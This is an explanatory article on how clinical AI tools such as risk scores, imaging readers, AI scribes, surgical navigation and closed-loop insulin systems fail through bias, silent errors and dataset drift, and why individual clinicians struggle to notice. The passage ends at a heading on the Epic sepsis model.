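# How medical AI tools fail, how clinicians can notice, and how they take over

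## What can go wrong with a clinical AI tool, and who is meant to notice?

A clinical AI tool is software that has learned from data and that people use in patient care, either on its own or as part of a device. Challen (2019), in *Emerging Safety Issues in Artificial Intelligence*, contrasts such tools with traditional decision aids, which follow rules that experts write and can trace to a source. A machine-learning system builds its own model of a problem from past cases, so its behaviour depends on which cases it learned from, and often nobody can look up the reason for a given answer.

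The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, let the first two medical AI tools onto the market in 1995, both for cervical cancer screening, according to Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a reprinted Reuters investigation. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a software vendor's guide, counts 1,614 entries on the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices after the update of September 4, 2026. The list omits many health AI tools because the FDA regulates only a subset of them as medical devices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Software that drafts a doctor's notes mostly falls outside that subset.

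Any of these tools can work less well for some groups of patients than for others, give a wrong answer while appearing to work, or stop working. Hospitals have committees and IT departments to oversee the tools, but the person beside the patient when something goes wrong is usually a nurse or a doctor. The usual plan is for that person to notice the problem and carry on without the tool.

### The tools and their spread

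Most of the AI tools on the FDA's list read medical images, and radiology alone accounts for 76% of the list. These tools measure a structure on a scan, outline a suspected tumour or move an urgent case up the radiologist's queue. *How AI is used in FDA-authorized medical devices* (Singh, Bapna and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 1,016 authorisations and found that image analysis was the most common use, though its share has lately fallen. However, the number of devices is a poor guide to how doctors use AI. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 17% of physicians used AI to assist diagnosis, while 39% used it to summarise medical research.

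A risk score estimates how likely a patient is to, for example, collapse on the ward or be readmitted after discharge. It uses data in the patient's record, such as pulse, blood results and age. In 2024, 71% of US hospitals had predictive AI of this sort in their electronic record system, up from 66% a year earlier, according to ONC's *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, a survey analysis by the US government's health IT office. The figure was 86% among hospitals that belong to a multi-hospital system and 37% among independent hospitals. Of the hospitals with predictive AI, 80% used models from the company that supplies their record system, so a nurse who doubts a score may find that nobody at the hospital helped make it.

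Language models, which learn from large amounts of text to generate new text, have entered hospitals mainly as tools for paperwork. An AI scribe records the conversation between doctor and patient and drafts the note. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) found that 62.6% of US hospitals using Epic, the country's largest supplier of electronic records, had adopted one by June 2025. That figure overstates daily use because it includes every hospital whose parent system had installed a scribe or was still installing it. Surveys of doctors give lower numbers. The American Medical Association found that 28% used AI for visit notes, charts or billing codes and another 28% (presumably with some overlap) used it to summarise a patient's chart. Doximity, a professional network for physicians, found that 29% used voice-based documentation tools in January 2026, up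 from 20% the previous April.

Surgical navigation shows a surgeon where an instrument is inside the body, much as a satnav shows a car on a map. The maker of TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery, has added AI that uses machine learning to identify parts of the patient's anatomy and calculate the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon picks.

A closed-loop device measures a bodily variable and automatically adjusts treatment to keep it near a target. The most common example is the hybrid closed-loop insulin system for type 1 diabetes, in which the pancreas cannot make insulin. *Artificial pancreas transforming lives of thousands of children and young people*, from NICE, the body that advises England's health service on treatments, describes the system's three parts: a sensor that continuously measures glucose, a pump that delivers insulin, and an algorithm that adjusts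 the pump based on the sensor's readings. The system is "hybrid" because the user still has to enter the carbohydrate in each meal. *NPDA 2024/25 results at a glance* (2026), from the Royal College of Paediatrics and Child Health's national audit, reports that 62% of children with type 1 diabetes used such a system, up from 36% the year before. Use is much lower among adults, and the figure across all ages in England is 18%, according to The Diabetes Times' *World-first NHS artificial pancreas rollout helps children with diabetes*.

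### From advice to action

A clinician's responsibilities when using a tool depend on how directly its output reaches the patient. In the conceptual paper *Operationalizing trustworthy artificial intelligence in clinical and operational workflows*, Khashu (2026) urges hospitals to decide in advance which tasks a tool automates, which it only assists with, and which only humans do. In practice, tools fall along a scale of automation.

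Assistive tools, at one end of the range, give advice or a draft that a clinician then acts on. For example, a radiologist looks at a spot the tool has marked and decides whether it is a tumour, or a doctor reads a note the tool has drafted, corrects it and signs it. The clinician's job is to judge each output before it affects the patient, and in principle there is usually time to do so.

Surgical navigation is still assistive, since the surgeon holds the instrument, but there is much less time to catch an error. The display guides each movement as it happens, so a wrong position on the screen can lead to an injury within seconds. The surgeon has to keep comparing the display with the anatomy in view while operating.

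An autonomous tool carries out the task itself, with a clinician supervising or absent. A closed-loop insulin system does this between meals. CamDiab, which makes one, describes its algorithm in DISN UK's *‘National Pregnancy in Diabetes’ analysis reports promising outcomes for CamAPS FX* as designed "to autonomously compute and direct insulin delivery". Someone has to supervise the system by watching the glucose readings, responding to alarms, overriding the pump (rejecting or stopping its action) when it doses wrongly, and taking over with injections if it fails. At home this is the patient or a parent, but on a hospital ward it may be a nurse who has rarely handled the device.

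Some tools go further, and no clinician judges the individual case. LumineticsCore, which IntuitionLabs lists among the landmark clearances, checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and returns a result without a specialist reading them. Clinicians still decide whom to test and what to do about the result. Khashu notes that AI systems in health care rarely operate autonomously.

The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) compares clinicians' move from deciding to supervising with the change in pilots' work in the 1970s and 1980s, when autopilots took over much of the flying and left crews to monitor and intervene. At first, pilots missed warnings, trusted the automation too much and lost some of their manual skill. Research, redesign and training took years to reduce these problems.

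A tool's autonomy also depends on how people use it. A tool labelled assistive becomes autonomous in practice when a doctor signs its drafts without reading them.

### Three kinds of failure

Bias is a systematic difference in how well a tool works for different groups of patients. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* (Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues, 2026), a white paper for an American surgical society, describes a hypothetical tool that predicts complications after surgery and was trained mainly on data from white patients. The tool underestimates the risk for an African American patient, so the surgeon sees a reassuring number and may plan less monitoring than the patient needs.

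An analytic error is a wrong output from a tool that is running and appears normal. In another of the white paper's examples, a language model summarises a patient's tests before an operation and adds a history of irregular heartbeat, although the patient's heart is healthy. The false sentence reads as smoothly as the true ones around it. This is a hallucination, which is content that a language model states as fact without any basis in its source.

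Loss of function means that a tool, or part of it, stops working. For instance, if a child's glucose sensor loses its connection overnight, the insulin pump can no longer match the dose to the child's blood sugar.

Bias and analytic error can look identical at the bedside. A surgeon may recognize that one patient's risk estimate is too low, but only a comparison across many patients can show that the estimates are too low for one group in particular.

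### Failures without an alarm

A silent failure produces no alarm, error message or blank screen. Loss of function can be silent or obvious. The insulin pump in the example would normally sound an alarm, but a risk score that has stopped receiving new blood results might keep displaying yesterday's figure. Bias and analytic error are nearly always silent, because the software produces wrong answers by the same process as right ones. To make failures easier to notice, Khashu recommends that designers add confidence scores, as well as alerts for patients unlike those in the training data, but these help only where the software can detect the problem.

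Tuoi Tre News reports that at least 10 people have been injured and that the FDA has received unconfirmed reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events since 2021, when Acclarent added AI to TruDi, a system used in sinus surgery. Most of those injuries allegedly involved a display that showed the surgeon's instruments in the wrong place inside the patient's head. Such reports cannot establish a cause, and the system's present owner says no credible evidence links the injuries to the AI. If the allegations are right, the display seemed to be working while it showed surgeons the wrong location.

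Silent failures are the hardest for staff to catch because nothing prompts them to check. After an alarm, a nurse knows when to look and roughly where. Without one, the nurse has to suspect a problem unprompted, and needs independent evidence, such as an examination of the patient or a look at the original scan. The nurse also has to check every output, because a wrong one looks like all the others. Harm can build up in the meantime, since systems that fail silently, as Khashu puts it, may influence decisions long after they have ceased to be reliable.

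### What the accuracy figures mean on a ward

Even a tool that is working properly makes mistakes, and a developer's accuracy figures can be misleading about how many. For example, if 50 of 1,000 ward patients are deteriorating, a risk score with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity would miss 10 of them and falsely flag 95 of the other 950.

Sensitivity is the share of patients with a condition whom the tool flags. Here it flags 80% of the 50 patients with the condition, giving 40 true alerts and 10 misses. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the tool does not flag. Of the other 950 patients, it correctly does not flag 90%, or 855, and raises false alerts for the remaining 95.

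| | Deteriorating | Not deteriorating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

When the alert sounds, the nurse wants to know the positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have the condition. Here it is 40 out of 135, or about 30%. Although the tool's headline figures sound respectable, about seven in ten alerts will bring the nurse to a patient who is not deteriorating.

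The positive predictive value falls further when the condition is rarer. If only 10 of the 1,000 patients were deteriorating, the same tool would give 8 true alerts and 99 false ones, so about 7% of its alerts would be right. Something similar happened in a large Apple Watch study, where most wearers were at low risk. In early results that Challen cites, follow-up heart recordings confirmed only 34% of the watch's alerts for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm.

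False alerts waste time and wear down trust, but a nurse can identify one by checking the patient. The 10 misses are harder to notice because they are scattered among 865 unflagged patients, about one in every 87, and nothing on the screen distinguishes them. Ordinary rounds and observations will still catch some, but to find them all, staff would have to assess every unflagged patient, which is the work the tool was supposed to save. A risk score that is assistive for the patients it flags is therefore close to autonomous for the rest, because the tool doesn't prompt anyone to make a judgement about them.

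An overall figure can also hide bias. Suppose the 50 deteriorating patients fall into two groups of 25. A tool that catches 24 in one group and 16 in the other has a sensitivity of 80% overall, but 96% for the first group and 64% for the second.

### The clinician as the safety measure

Manufacturers and regulators commonly name clinician review as a safeguard against these failures. AI scribes produce drafts for a clinician to check. Medtronic, which makes implantable heart monitors, warns in its product literature that its AI can misclassify genuine abnormal rhythms, but the warning helps only if a doctor then looks for such errors. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Hashimoto and colleagues observe that developers design surgical AI systems on the assumption that the surgeon will provide critical oversight. In 2019, Challen had already described a general assumption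 that the clinician would interpret the system's recommendation and take control, and responsibility, when it was wrong.

Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output with too little checking, works against that plan. Researchers know it from aviation and have also found it in experiments with clinicians. Hashimoto and colleagues consider it particularly dangerous when the output is plausible but wrong.

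Hospitals, as well as clinicians, are meant to check AI tools. In ONC's survey, 82% of US hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024 said they evaluated it for accuracy and 74% said they evaluated it for bias, though only 57% checked all or most of their models for bias. About four in five monitored or re-evaluated tools after installing them. The rest risk another situation that Hashimoto and colleagues describe, in which a tool's performance slowly worsens and, because nobody audits it, the hospital finds out only when a patient is harmed.

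## How does bias arise, and can one clinician see it?

When a tool works worse for some patients, the bias mostly comes from its data, and developers rarely intend it. It can arise in four ways. The training data may include few patients from one group. The tool may predict a convenient stand-in for the thing that matters. The "right answers" in the training data may repeat doctors' past mistakes. The tool may also rely on readings from a device that is less accurate for some patients. A tool can have several of these problems at once.

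Researchers pay the most attention to bias that arises when some groups of patients are scarce in the data. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* (2026), a systematic review, sorted the sources of bias that researchers had reported and found that 38% concerned who was in the data and 19% concerned faulty labels. These percentages count reports and don't measure how much harm each problem does. A missing group is also the easiest problem to find, because it only requires counting the patients in each group.

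### Too few patients from one group

Training adjusts a model to lower its total error across all the cases it learns from. Suppose 950 of 1,000 training patients belong to group A and 50 to group B. A change to the model that corrects 19 errors in group A and causes 10 new ones in group B lowers the total by nine, so training keeps it. The error rate falls by 2 percentage points in group A and rises by 20 in group B. A developer who looks only at overall accuracy will see an improvement.

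Using a tool in another country can also mean using it on an unfamiliar group, because collections of medical images reflect the population of the place that gathered them, as Physics World's *AI algorithms in radiology* points out. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) describes an eye-disease tool that caught 87% of cases when its developers validated it. In public screening in northern India, it caught 60–80% of cases and wrongly flagged up to 86% of people without the disease (a specificity as low as 14%). Routine screening there also used cameras that took poorer pictures, which explains part of the drop.

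### Predicting a stand-in

The best-documented case of bias in a medical algorithm is a commercial risk score that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). By industry estimates, health systems applied tools of this type to about 200 million Americans a year. The researchers had the algorithm's inputs, its predictions, the quantity it was predicting and the patients' later health, which outsiders almost never see together.

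Health systems wanted the score to find the patients with the greatest health needs. Need is hard to measure, so the developer trained the algorithm to predict the next year's medical costs, which insurers already record. Sicker people usually cost more to treat, but among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for White patients. The researchers suggest several reasons, including difficulty seeing a doctor because of transport, jobs or childcare, lower trust in the health system, and discrimination. The algorithm did not use race as an input. It correctly predicted that certain patients would cost less, so it ranked them as needing less help.

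Patients in the top 3% of scores qualified for the programme automatically. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. The researchers simulated a fairer ranking by swapping healthier White patients above the cut-off for sicker Black patients below it, until patients of both races at the cut-off were equally ill. In this simulation, the share of automatically qualifying patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

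Checking the tool's predictions against actual costs would have revealed almost none of the bias. In the top 5% of scores, actual costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients, so the cost predictions were about equally good for both. When the researchers trained new models on the hospital's data, the highest-risk group was 14.1% Black if the model predicted costs and 26.7% Black if it predicted flare-ups of chronic illness. PBS's *Widely used algorithm for follow up care in hospitals is racially biased* reported that retraining the algorithm in this way cut the bias by 84%.

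### Labels that repeat old misses

A model that reads X-rays usually learns from images labelled with the answer it should give. These labels often come from what radiologists wrote at the time. Suppose 100 patients in each of two groups have a lung disease, and doctors spotted it in 90 patients from one group and 70 from the other. The other 40 patients' X-rays enter the training data labelled as healthy. A model that reproduces these labels perfectly will miss 10 sick patients in the first group and 30 in the second. If the test labels come from the same records, it will also get a perfect score.

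Concern about this problem in chest X-rays dates largely from 2021, when Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues published *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*. They trained models on three public collections totalling 707,626 images and counted how often the models classified a sick patient as healthy. In the one collection that recorded race and insurance, the models made this error more often for women, Black and Hispanic patients, people under 20, and patients on Medicaid, the US insurance programme for people on low incomes. A shortage of images from these groups can't be the whole explanation, because women accounted for 48% of the images. The researchers suspected the labels, which software had extracted from radiologists' reports.

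That suspicion is hard to prove because of biases in the datasets, as Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) argued in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*. If the labels are wrong more often for one group, error rates calculated from them are wrong too, and the true gap could be larger or smaller. The pattern also differed in one of the three collections, where men and people over 80 were worst off, although researchers estimated the rate for the over-80s from only 37 scans.

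Newer models can learn without disease labels, but they still show gaps between demographic groups. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested CheXzero, which learned by matching X-rays with the text of their reports. On 666 X-rays that radiologists had labelled for the test, the model detected three conditions about as well as practising radiologists or better, but its rate of missed disease differed between groups much more than theirs did. In a Spanish collection of X-rays, the gap between women and men was larger than 5 percentage points for 31 of the 48 findings examined.

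Doctors' old judgements may still be part of the cause, since they wrote the reports. The model may also be using group membership as a shortcut to a diagnosis, because Yang and colleagues used its internal data to predict patients' race from X-rays far better than chance. AHRQ compares this mistake to a toddler with a shape-sorting toy who learns to match blocks by colour and then fails when given a new set.

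### A device that measures some patients less well

A pulse oximeter is a clip that shines red and infrared light through a finger and estimates the blood's oxygen level from the light that gets through. Skin pigment affects the reading. An AI risk score may use that reading as an input, and it has no way to correct a 95% that should have been 93%. Even a model with no bias of its own would then underestimate the risk for patients with darker skin.

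Doctors have known about the problem for decades. *The Silent Saboteur*, a teaching case, cites an older US study of patients whose oximeters showed 92–96%. The true oxygen level was below 88% in 11.7% of Black patients and 3.6% of white patients. Studies like this used race in place of skin colour, which made the size of the error hard to measure.

Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, measured skin tone with an instrument in 903 intensive-care patients in England. They tested five fingertip oximeter models that the health service had given to people at home with covid-19, and compared the readings with arterial blood samples. At the same true oxygen level, readings were only 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher in patients with darker skin.

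This small difference had a large effect on which patients appeared safe. When the true level was 92% or lower, the oximeters read above 94% in 1.2–26.9% of cases for patients with lighter skin and 7.6–62.2% for patients with darker skin, depending on the model. Many patients have levels close to the cut-off, so a one-point shift can move many of them across it. For the same reason, false alarms were less common for patients with darker skin. The results may not apply to hospital-grade oximeters, which the researchers did not test, or to people who are less ill.

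Regulators have been slow to require tests that would catch this. Under the current international standard, manufacturers need to test an oximeter on only 10 people, with no requirement about skin tone. In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance that recommends testing on at least 150 people with a range of skin tones. It would still accept a difference of 1.5 points between light and dark skin, the top of the range that Martin and colleagues found.

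### Language models

A language model learns from so much text that nobody can inspect its labels for bias, so researchers test it by giving it the same case many times and changing only who the patient is. The results from 2025 and 2026 conflict.

In one of the largest tests, described in Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), researchers gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds. The models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients and advised no further tests more often for low-income ones. They also recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026), so bias can mean too much care as well as too little. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues,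 2026) reports differences by sex and race in emergency triage, and *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* (2025) found that the Chinese model Qwen suggested women had less need for pain medication.

The strongest contrary evidence comes from *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026), which tested 17 models on cases of patients in pain, varying race and sex. In the main set of 1,386 comparisons, no difference was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Ratings of pain severity were practically the same for every group. The results for opioids were less certain, and a smaller first study could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points.

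Young and Matthews argue that many earlier audits overlooked noise. A language model often changes its answer when asked the same question twice, so different answers for different patients aren't necessarily a sign of bias. The criticism is fair, but noise probably doesn't explain the Mount Sinai results, which covered 1.7 million answers and held up after statistical correction. The tasks also differed, and a model could be biased about mental health but not about pain.

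Models may also have merely learned to be careful when a prompt mentions race. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* (2026) concludes that safety training masks biases without removing them. Young and Matthews tried to avoid this problem by giving some patients only a name that suggested their race and sex, and still found no difference. But bias can enter through the medical notes. In *Artificial Intolerance* (2026), all nine leading models tended to advise less intensive treatment when the notes contained stigmatising language. A doctor who writes dismissively about a patient can therefore skew the tool's advice to the next doctor.

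### Why one clinician rarely sees the gap

Suppose a tool catches 90% of affected patients overall but only 80% in one group, and a doctor meets 20 affected patients from that group in a year. The doctor should expect 4 misses instead of 2, but numbers this small vary a lot by chance.

| Misses among 20 affected patients | Chance if sensitivity is 90% | Chance if sensitivity is 80% |
|---|---|---|
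| 0 or 1 | 39% | 7% |
| 2 or 3 | 48% | 34% |
| 4 or more | 13% | 59% |

A doctor who grew suspicious at 4 misses would wrongly suspect a fair tool in 13% of years and overlook the biased tool in 41%. The doctor would need about 200 affected patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size if it exists (the study's power), with only a 5% chance of reporting a gap that doesn't exist (its significance level). At 20 patients a year, that would take a decade, and by then the hospital would probably have replaced the tool. If the gap were much wider, with the tool catching 96% of affected patients in one group and 64% in the other, about 25 in each group would be enough.

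Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that the doctor hears about every miss. A patient whose cancer the tool overlooked may turn up a year later at another hospital. Looking harder at the images doesn't help much either. Yang and colleagues asked three radiologists, each with more than 10 years' experience, to judge patients' race from chest X-rays, and they did barely better than guessing. If a model is using race as a shortcut, a radiologist can't see that in the image. *Possible Bias in Supervised Deep Learning Algorithms for CT Lung Nodule Detection* (2022) makes the same point about scans more generally.

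In practice, doctors corrected very little of the bias in the algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied. The algorithm referred patients with above-average scores to their own doctors, who saw extra information from the record and decided whether to enrol them in the programme. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random among those with the same score would have given 18.3%, and picking the patients likely to be sickest at each score would have given 26.9%.

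### Clinicians are biased too

A biased tool may still be fairer than the doctors it advises, whose own record is poor in places. Young and Matthews cite a study of emergency departments in which 60% of women and 67% of men received pain relief, despite similar pain scores. They also cite a study in which half of a group of White medical students and trainee doctors held false beliefs about biological differences between Black and White people. Those who held these beliefs rated a Black patient's pain lower.

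Direct comparisons of bias in AI tools and clinicians give mixed results. For chest X-rays, Yang and colleagues found larger gaps in the model than in the radiologists, though only three radiologists took part. For pain, language models look less biased than doctors, but the models answered written cases while the doctors were treating real people in busy departments. *Developing an integrated algorithm to support autism diagnostic decisions* (2026) found that the algorithm under-diagnosed children from marginalised groups, whom the standard diagnostic measures had over-diagnosed. A clinician who tries to compensate for a familiar bias could therefore make the tool's error worse.

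The decision a clinician makes with the tool's advice matters most on a ward. Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, showed 50 US doctors a video of a patient with chest pain. Half saw a white man and half saw a Black woman, both following the same script. After advice from GPT-4, an older language model, the doctors' scores rose from 47% to 65% for the man and from 63% to 80% for the woman. The improvement was about the same for both patients, so the original gap in favour of the Black woman remained. That gap arose perhaps because the doctors knew a researcher was watching. The trial used a single case and unbiased advice, so it can't show whether doctors would resist a biased tool. Other researchers have tested that by giving clinicians deliberately biased models.

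### What a clinician can do for one patient

A clinician can ask whether anyone tested the tool on people like this patient, but often there will be no answer. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* cites a review, covering about a decade, which found that fewer than 30% of authorised devices disclosed the demographic make-up of their training data. Hashimoto and colleagues add that a surgeon working alone may have no practical way to judge that data. Without an answer, it makes sense to give the tool's output less weight, especially when it is reassuring and the patient looks unwell.

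It also helps to know which inputs are unreliable. Martin and colleagues advise clinicians to read an oximeter alongside other signs and to trust the trend over any single reading, particularly in patients with darker skin. Clinicians can't correct the reading by subtracting a fixed amount, because the error depends on the device, the skin tone and the oxygen level. If the answer matters and the patient is in hospital, a blood sample from an artery can confirm the oxygen level. With a language model, the input to check is the note, including any dismissive wording from an earlier clinician.

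Finally, a clinician can report a suspicious case even when it proves nothing by itself, so that the hospital can pool it with others. Ten doctors who each see 20 affected patients from a group in a year together see 200.

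## How do prediction, imaging and navigation tools give wrong answers without warning?

A tool can be wrong about any patient, not only those in groups affected by bias. These analytic errors often begin with a change outside the software. For example, a hospital buys a new scanner or an epidemic brings in a different kind of patient, and the tool keeps applying what it learned from older data. Dataset shift is a mismatch between the data a tool learned from and the data it now receives. It is the usual cause of drift, a change in the tool's performance over time.

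The 2025 review *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* distinguishes sharp drops in performance from gradual declines, which may go unnoticed unless someone monitors the tool continuously. Staff may notice a sharp drop by comparing this week's alerts with last week's, but few will remember what the alerts were like two years ago.

### New scanners, blood tests and record systems

An imaging tool processes a scan as a grid of brightness values, which depend on the scanner as well as the patient. Radiologists soon adjust to a new scanner's slightly different contrast, but a model usually stays the same until someone retrains or recalibrates it.

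Even a strong tool can need adjusting for new data. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026), researchers ran Google's mammography AI on 115,973 past mammograms from five NHS screening services. It caught 54.1% of cancers, while the first human reader caught 43.7%. They then ran it on new cases at 12 sites without letting it affect care. The new data differed enough that they had to reset the tool's cut-off for flagging a mammogram.

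Differences between machines are common. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (2026) covered most of the machines in the UK's breast screening programme (498) and found a range of image-processing versions, settings and radiation doses. The audit didn't measure how these differences affect AI tools. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (2026) compared AI performance on three devices, and found that giving each device its own cut-off for flagging mammograms reduced the number flagged by nearly a third.

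According to *Acquisition state behaves as a structured, measurable variable governing lung-nodule AI* (2026), the way a CT scanner turns its raw data into a picture can change a tool's measurements of a lung nodule, and noise in the picture can affect whether the tool detects the nodule. The technical information stored with each scan did not reveal these differences, so they are hard to find even for a hospital that looks for them.

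A model can also become wrong when a laboratory changes its tests. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. Older tests were rarely positive except after a heart attack, while newer, more sensitive ones are also positive in many other conditions. A model trained on the older tests would wrongly flag heart attacks in many patients with those other conditions after the laboratory switched.

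A model can get worse even when only the record-keeping changes. Finlayson and colleagues' supplement to that article describes a model for predicting deaths in intensive care that suddenly got worse after the hospital changed its data software, which recorded identical measurements in a subtly different way. The model worked again after researchers changed how they fed it the data.

At the bedside, the clue to all these problems is that they start on a particular date. If a score starts flagging twice as many patients on the Monday after an upgrade, the cause is probably the upgrade rather than a change in the patients. But staff can miss the connection, because a nurse who knows about a new blood test may not know that the risk score uses it, and the IT team, who know what the score uses, may not have heard about the test.

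### When only the patients change

A tool's alerts can become less trustworthy even if every machine and every line of code stays the same. The positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, depends on how common the condition is:

Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

This example uses the same risk score as the earlier one of 1,000 ward patients, with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and changes only the prevalence.

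| Prevalence | Correct alerts, as a share of all patients | False alerts, as a share of all patients | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.80 × 0.05 = 4.0% | 0.10 × 0.95 = 9.5% | 29.6% |
| 1% | 0.80 × 0.01 = 0.8% | 0.10 × 0.99 = 9.9% | 7.5% |

A tool's alerts can become less reliable when a hospital extends it from its sickest wards to its healthier ones. If deterioration is one-fifth as common there, correct alerts fall by four-fifths for the same number of patients. The number of false alerts hardly changes, because few patients were deteriorating even on the sickest wards. A nurse who used to find a deteriorating patient at about every third alert now finds one at about every thirteenth, and could reasonably conclude that the software has broken.

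A risk score that the US Veterans Health Administration uses for more than 5 million people a year had a milder version of this problem. The score predicts who will die or go into hospital within 90 days. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) compared the score's predictions from 2016 with those from 2020. The share of veterans who died or went into hospital fell from 3.8% to 3.0%, and the share of flags that were correct fell from 18.3% to 14.3%. The score still flagged about 48% of the veterans who died or went into hospital.

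The researchers defined high risk as the top tenth of scores, so the model flagged the same number of veterans even as fewer fell ill. They estimated that this drift produced 18,288 extra false positives. Rebuilding the model without the inputs that had changed most did not reduce the drift, which is consistent with falling prevalence causing most of it.

A change in patients can also alter what a symptom means. Before covid-19, a fever in a hospital patient was a useful sign of bacterial sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In spring 2020, many feverish patients had covid instead. Finlayson and colleagues report that the University of Michigan's hospital switched off its sepsis alert that April because of the false alarms. University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* describes a jump in alerts from the same model across four health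 systems, even though the hospitals had fewer patients. This dataset shift was unusually easy to notice because everyone on the wards knew that a new disease had arrived.

### Learning the wrong clue

A model learns whatever patterns help it give the right answers in its training data, including patterns unrelated to disease. Suppose a hospital has one X-ray machine in its emergency department, where 40 of 100 patients have a broken hip, and another in its outpatient clinic, where 5 of 100 do. A model that labeled every image from the emergency machine as a fracture would catch 40 of the 45 fractures without using any information about bones.

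In a study that Finlayson and colleagues cite, researchers gave a model only hip X-rays, and it learned to detect the scanner's make and model and the date of the X-ray order and to rely heavily on them. Its accuracy dropped significantly when the researchers compared patients who were alike in these respects. Another study tested a commercial melanoma detection tool on the same moles before and after someone drew on the skin with a surgical marker. The tool's specificity differed by up to 40% depending on the ink. Doctors often mark moles that worry them, so ink may have been more common around the cancers in the training images.

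Risk scores can rely on irrelevant markers in the patient's record. In another study in the supplement, the time a laboratory test was ordered mattered more to a predictive model than the result did for up to 86% of tests. A doctor who orders a blood test at three in the morning is usually worried about the patient, so the model is partly predicting from the doctor's worry. If the hospital later makes that test routine for everyone on the ward, the risk scores may rise even though nobody is sicker.

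When a tool relies on an irrelevant clue, the error is hard to spot because the clue often leads to the right answer. The error shows when an irrelevant detail changes and the output changes too, such as when a repeat X-ray on another machine gets a different result, but clinicians seldom have two such images to compare.

### Missing, old and misfiled data

When a blood result is missing, software may fill in an average or treat the missing result as information, as the veterans' score does for some tests. A missing test is normally mildly reassuring, because doctors order fewer tests for people who seem well, but this doesn't hold when patients miss tests for some other reason.

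Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system, uses an algorithm that estimates each cancer outpatient's risk of dying within 180 days. If the risk is 10% or more, the system prompts the doctor to consider discussing the patient's wishes for future care. *Performance Drift in a Mortality Prediction Algorithm during the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic* (Parikh, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) studied 237,336 appointments from January 2019 to December 2020, comparing the period before the pandemic with June to December 2020.

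The algorithm's sensitivity fell from 58.8% to 42.3%, and the share of appointments it marked as high-risk fell from 35.0% to 28.2%. The patients' ages, other illnesses and overall death rate were about the same as before, but the share of appointments with no recent blood tests had risen from 17.7% to 24.1%, and the share held remotely had risen from almost none to 26.4%. The average predicted risk was 1.5% for appointments without recent tests and 14.0% for the rest. Some of that gap probably reflects a real difference in risk, since healthier patients need fewer tests, but patients who stayed away for fear of infection would have looked healthier than they were.

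Parikh and colleagues could not prove that missing tests caused the decline. They studied a single health system and had no data on factors such as how advanced each patient's cancer was. Scores also began to return to normal towards the end of 2020. The consequences for patients may still have been serious. Parikh told KFF Health News that the tool had failed hundreds of times to prompt a conversation that a patient needed. *Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money* put the decline at 7 percentage points, which seems to be the drop in high-risk appointments. The drop in sensitivity was more than twice as large.

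A doctor with 20 appointments a week would have received about seven prompts before the pandemic and between five and six afterwards. Hardly anyone would notice that difference. A routine technical check found the problem, but a check can miss such a decline if it uses the wrong measure. The journal version, *Performance drift in a mortality prediction algorithm among patients with cancer* (2022), reports that the algorithm's overall ability to tell high-risk from low-risk patients had not markedly declined. That measure averages over every possible cut-off, but doctors received prompts at only one.

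Tools can also give wrong answers when they use old data, such as yesterday's blood results, or another patient's data. If a technician files Mr Smith's scan under Mr Jones's name, an imaging tool may read the scan perfectly but report a tumour that Mr Jones doesn't have. The score or report will look normal in both cases, but clinicians can find clues in the inputs, such as a blood result with the wrong date or a scan showing a metal hip in a patient who never had a hip replacement.

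### The Epic sepsis model and the alert threshold

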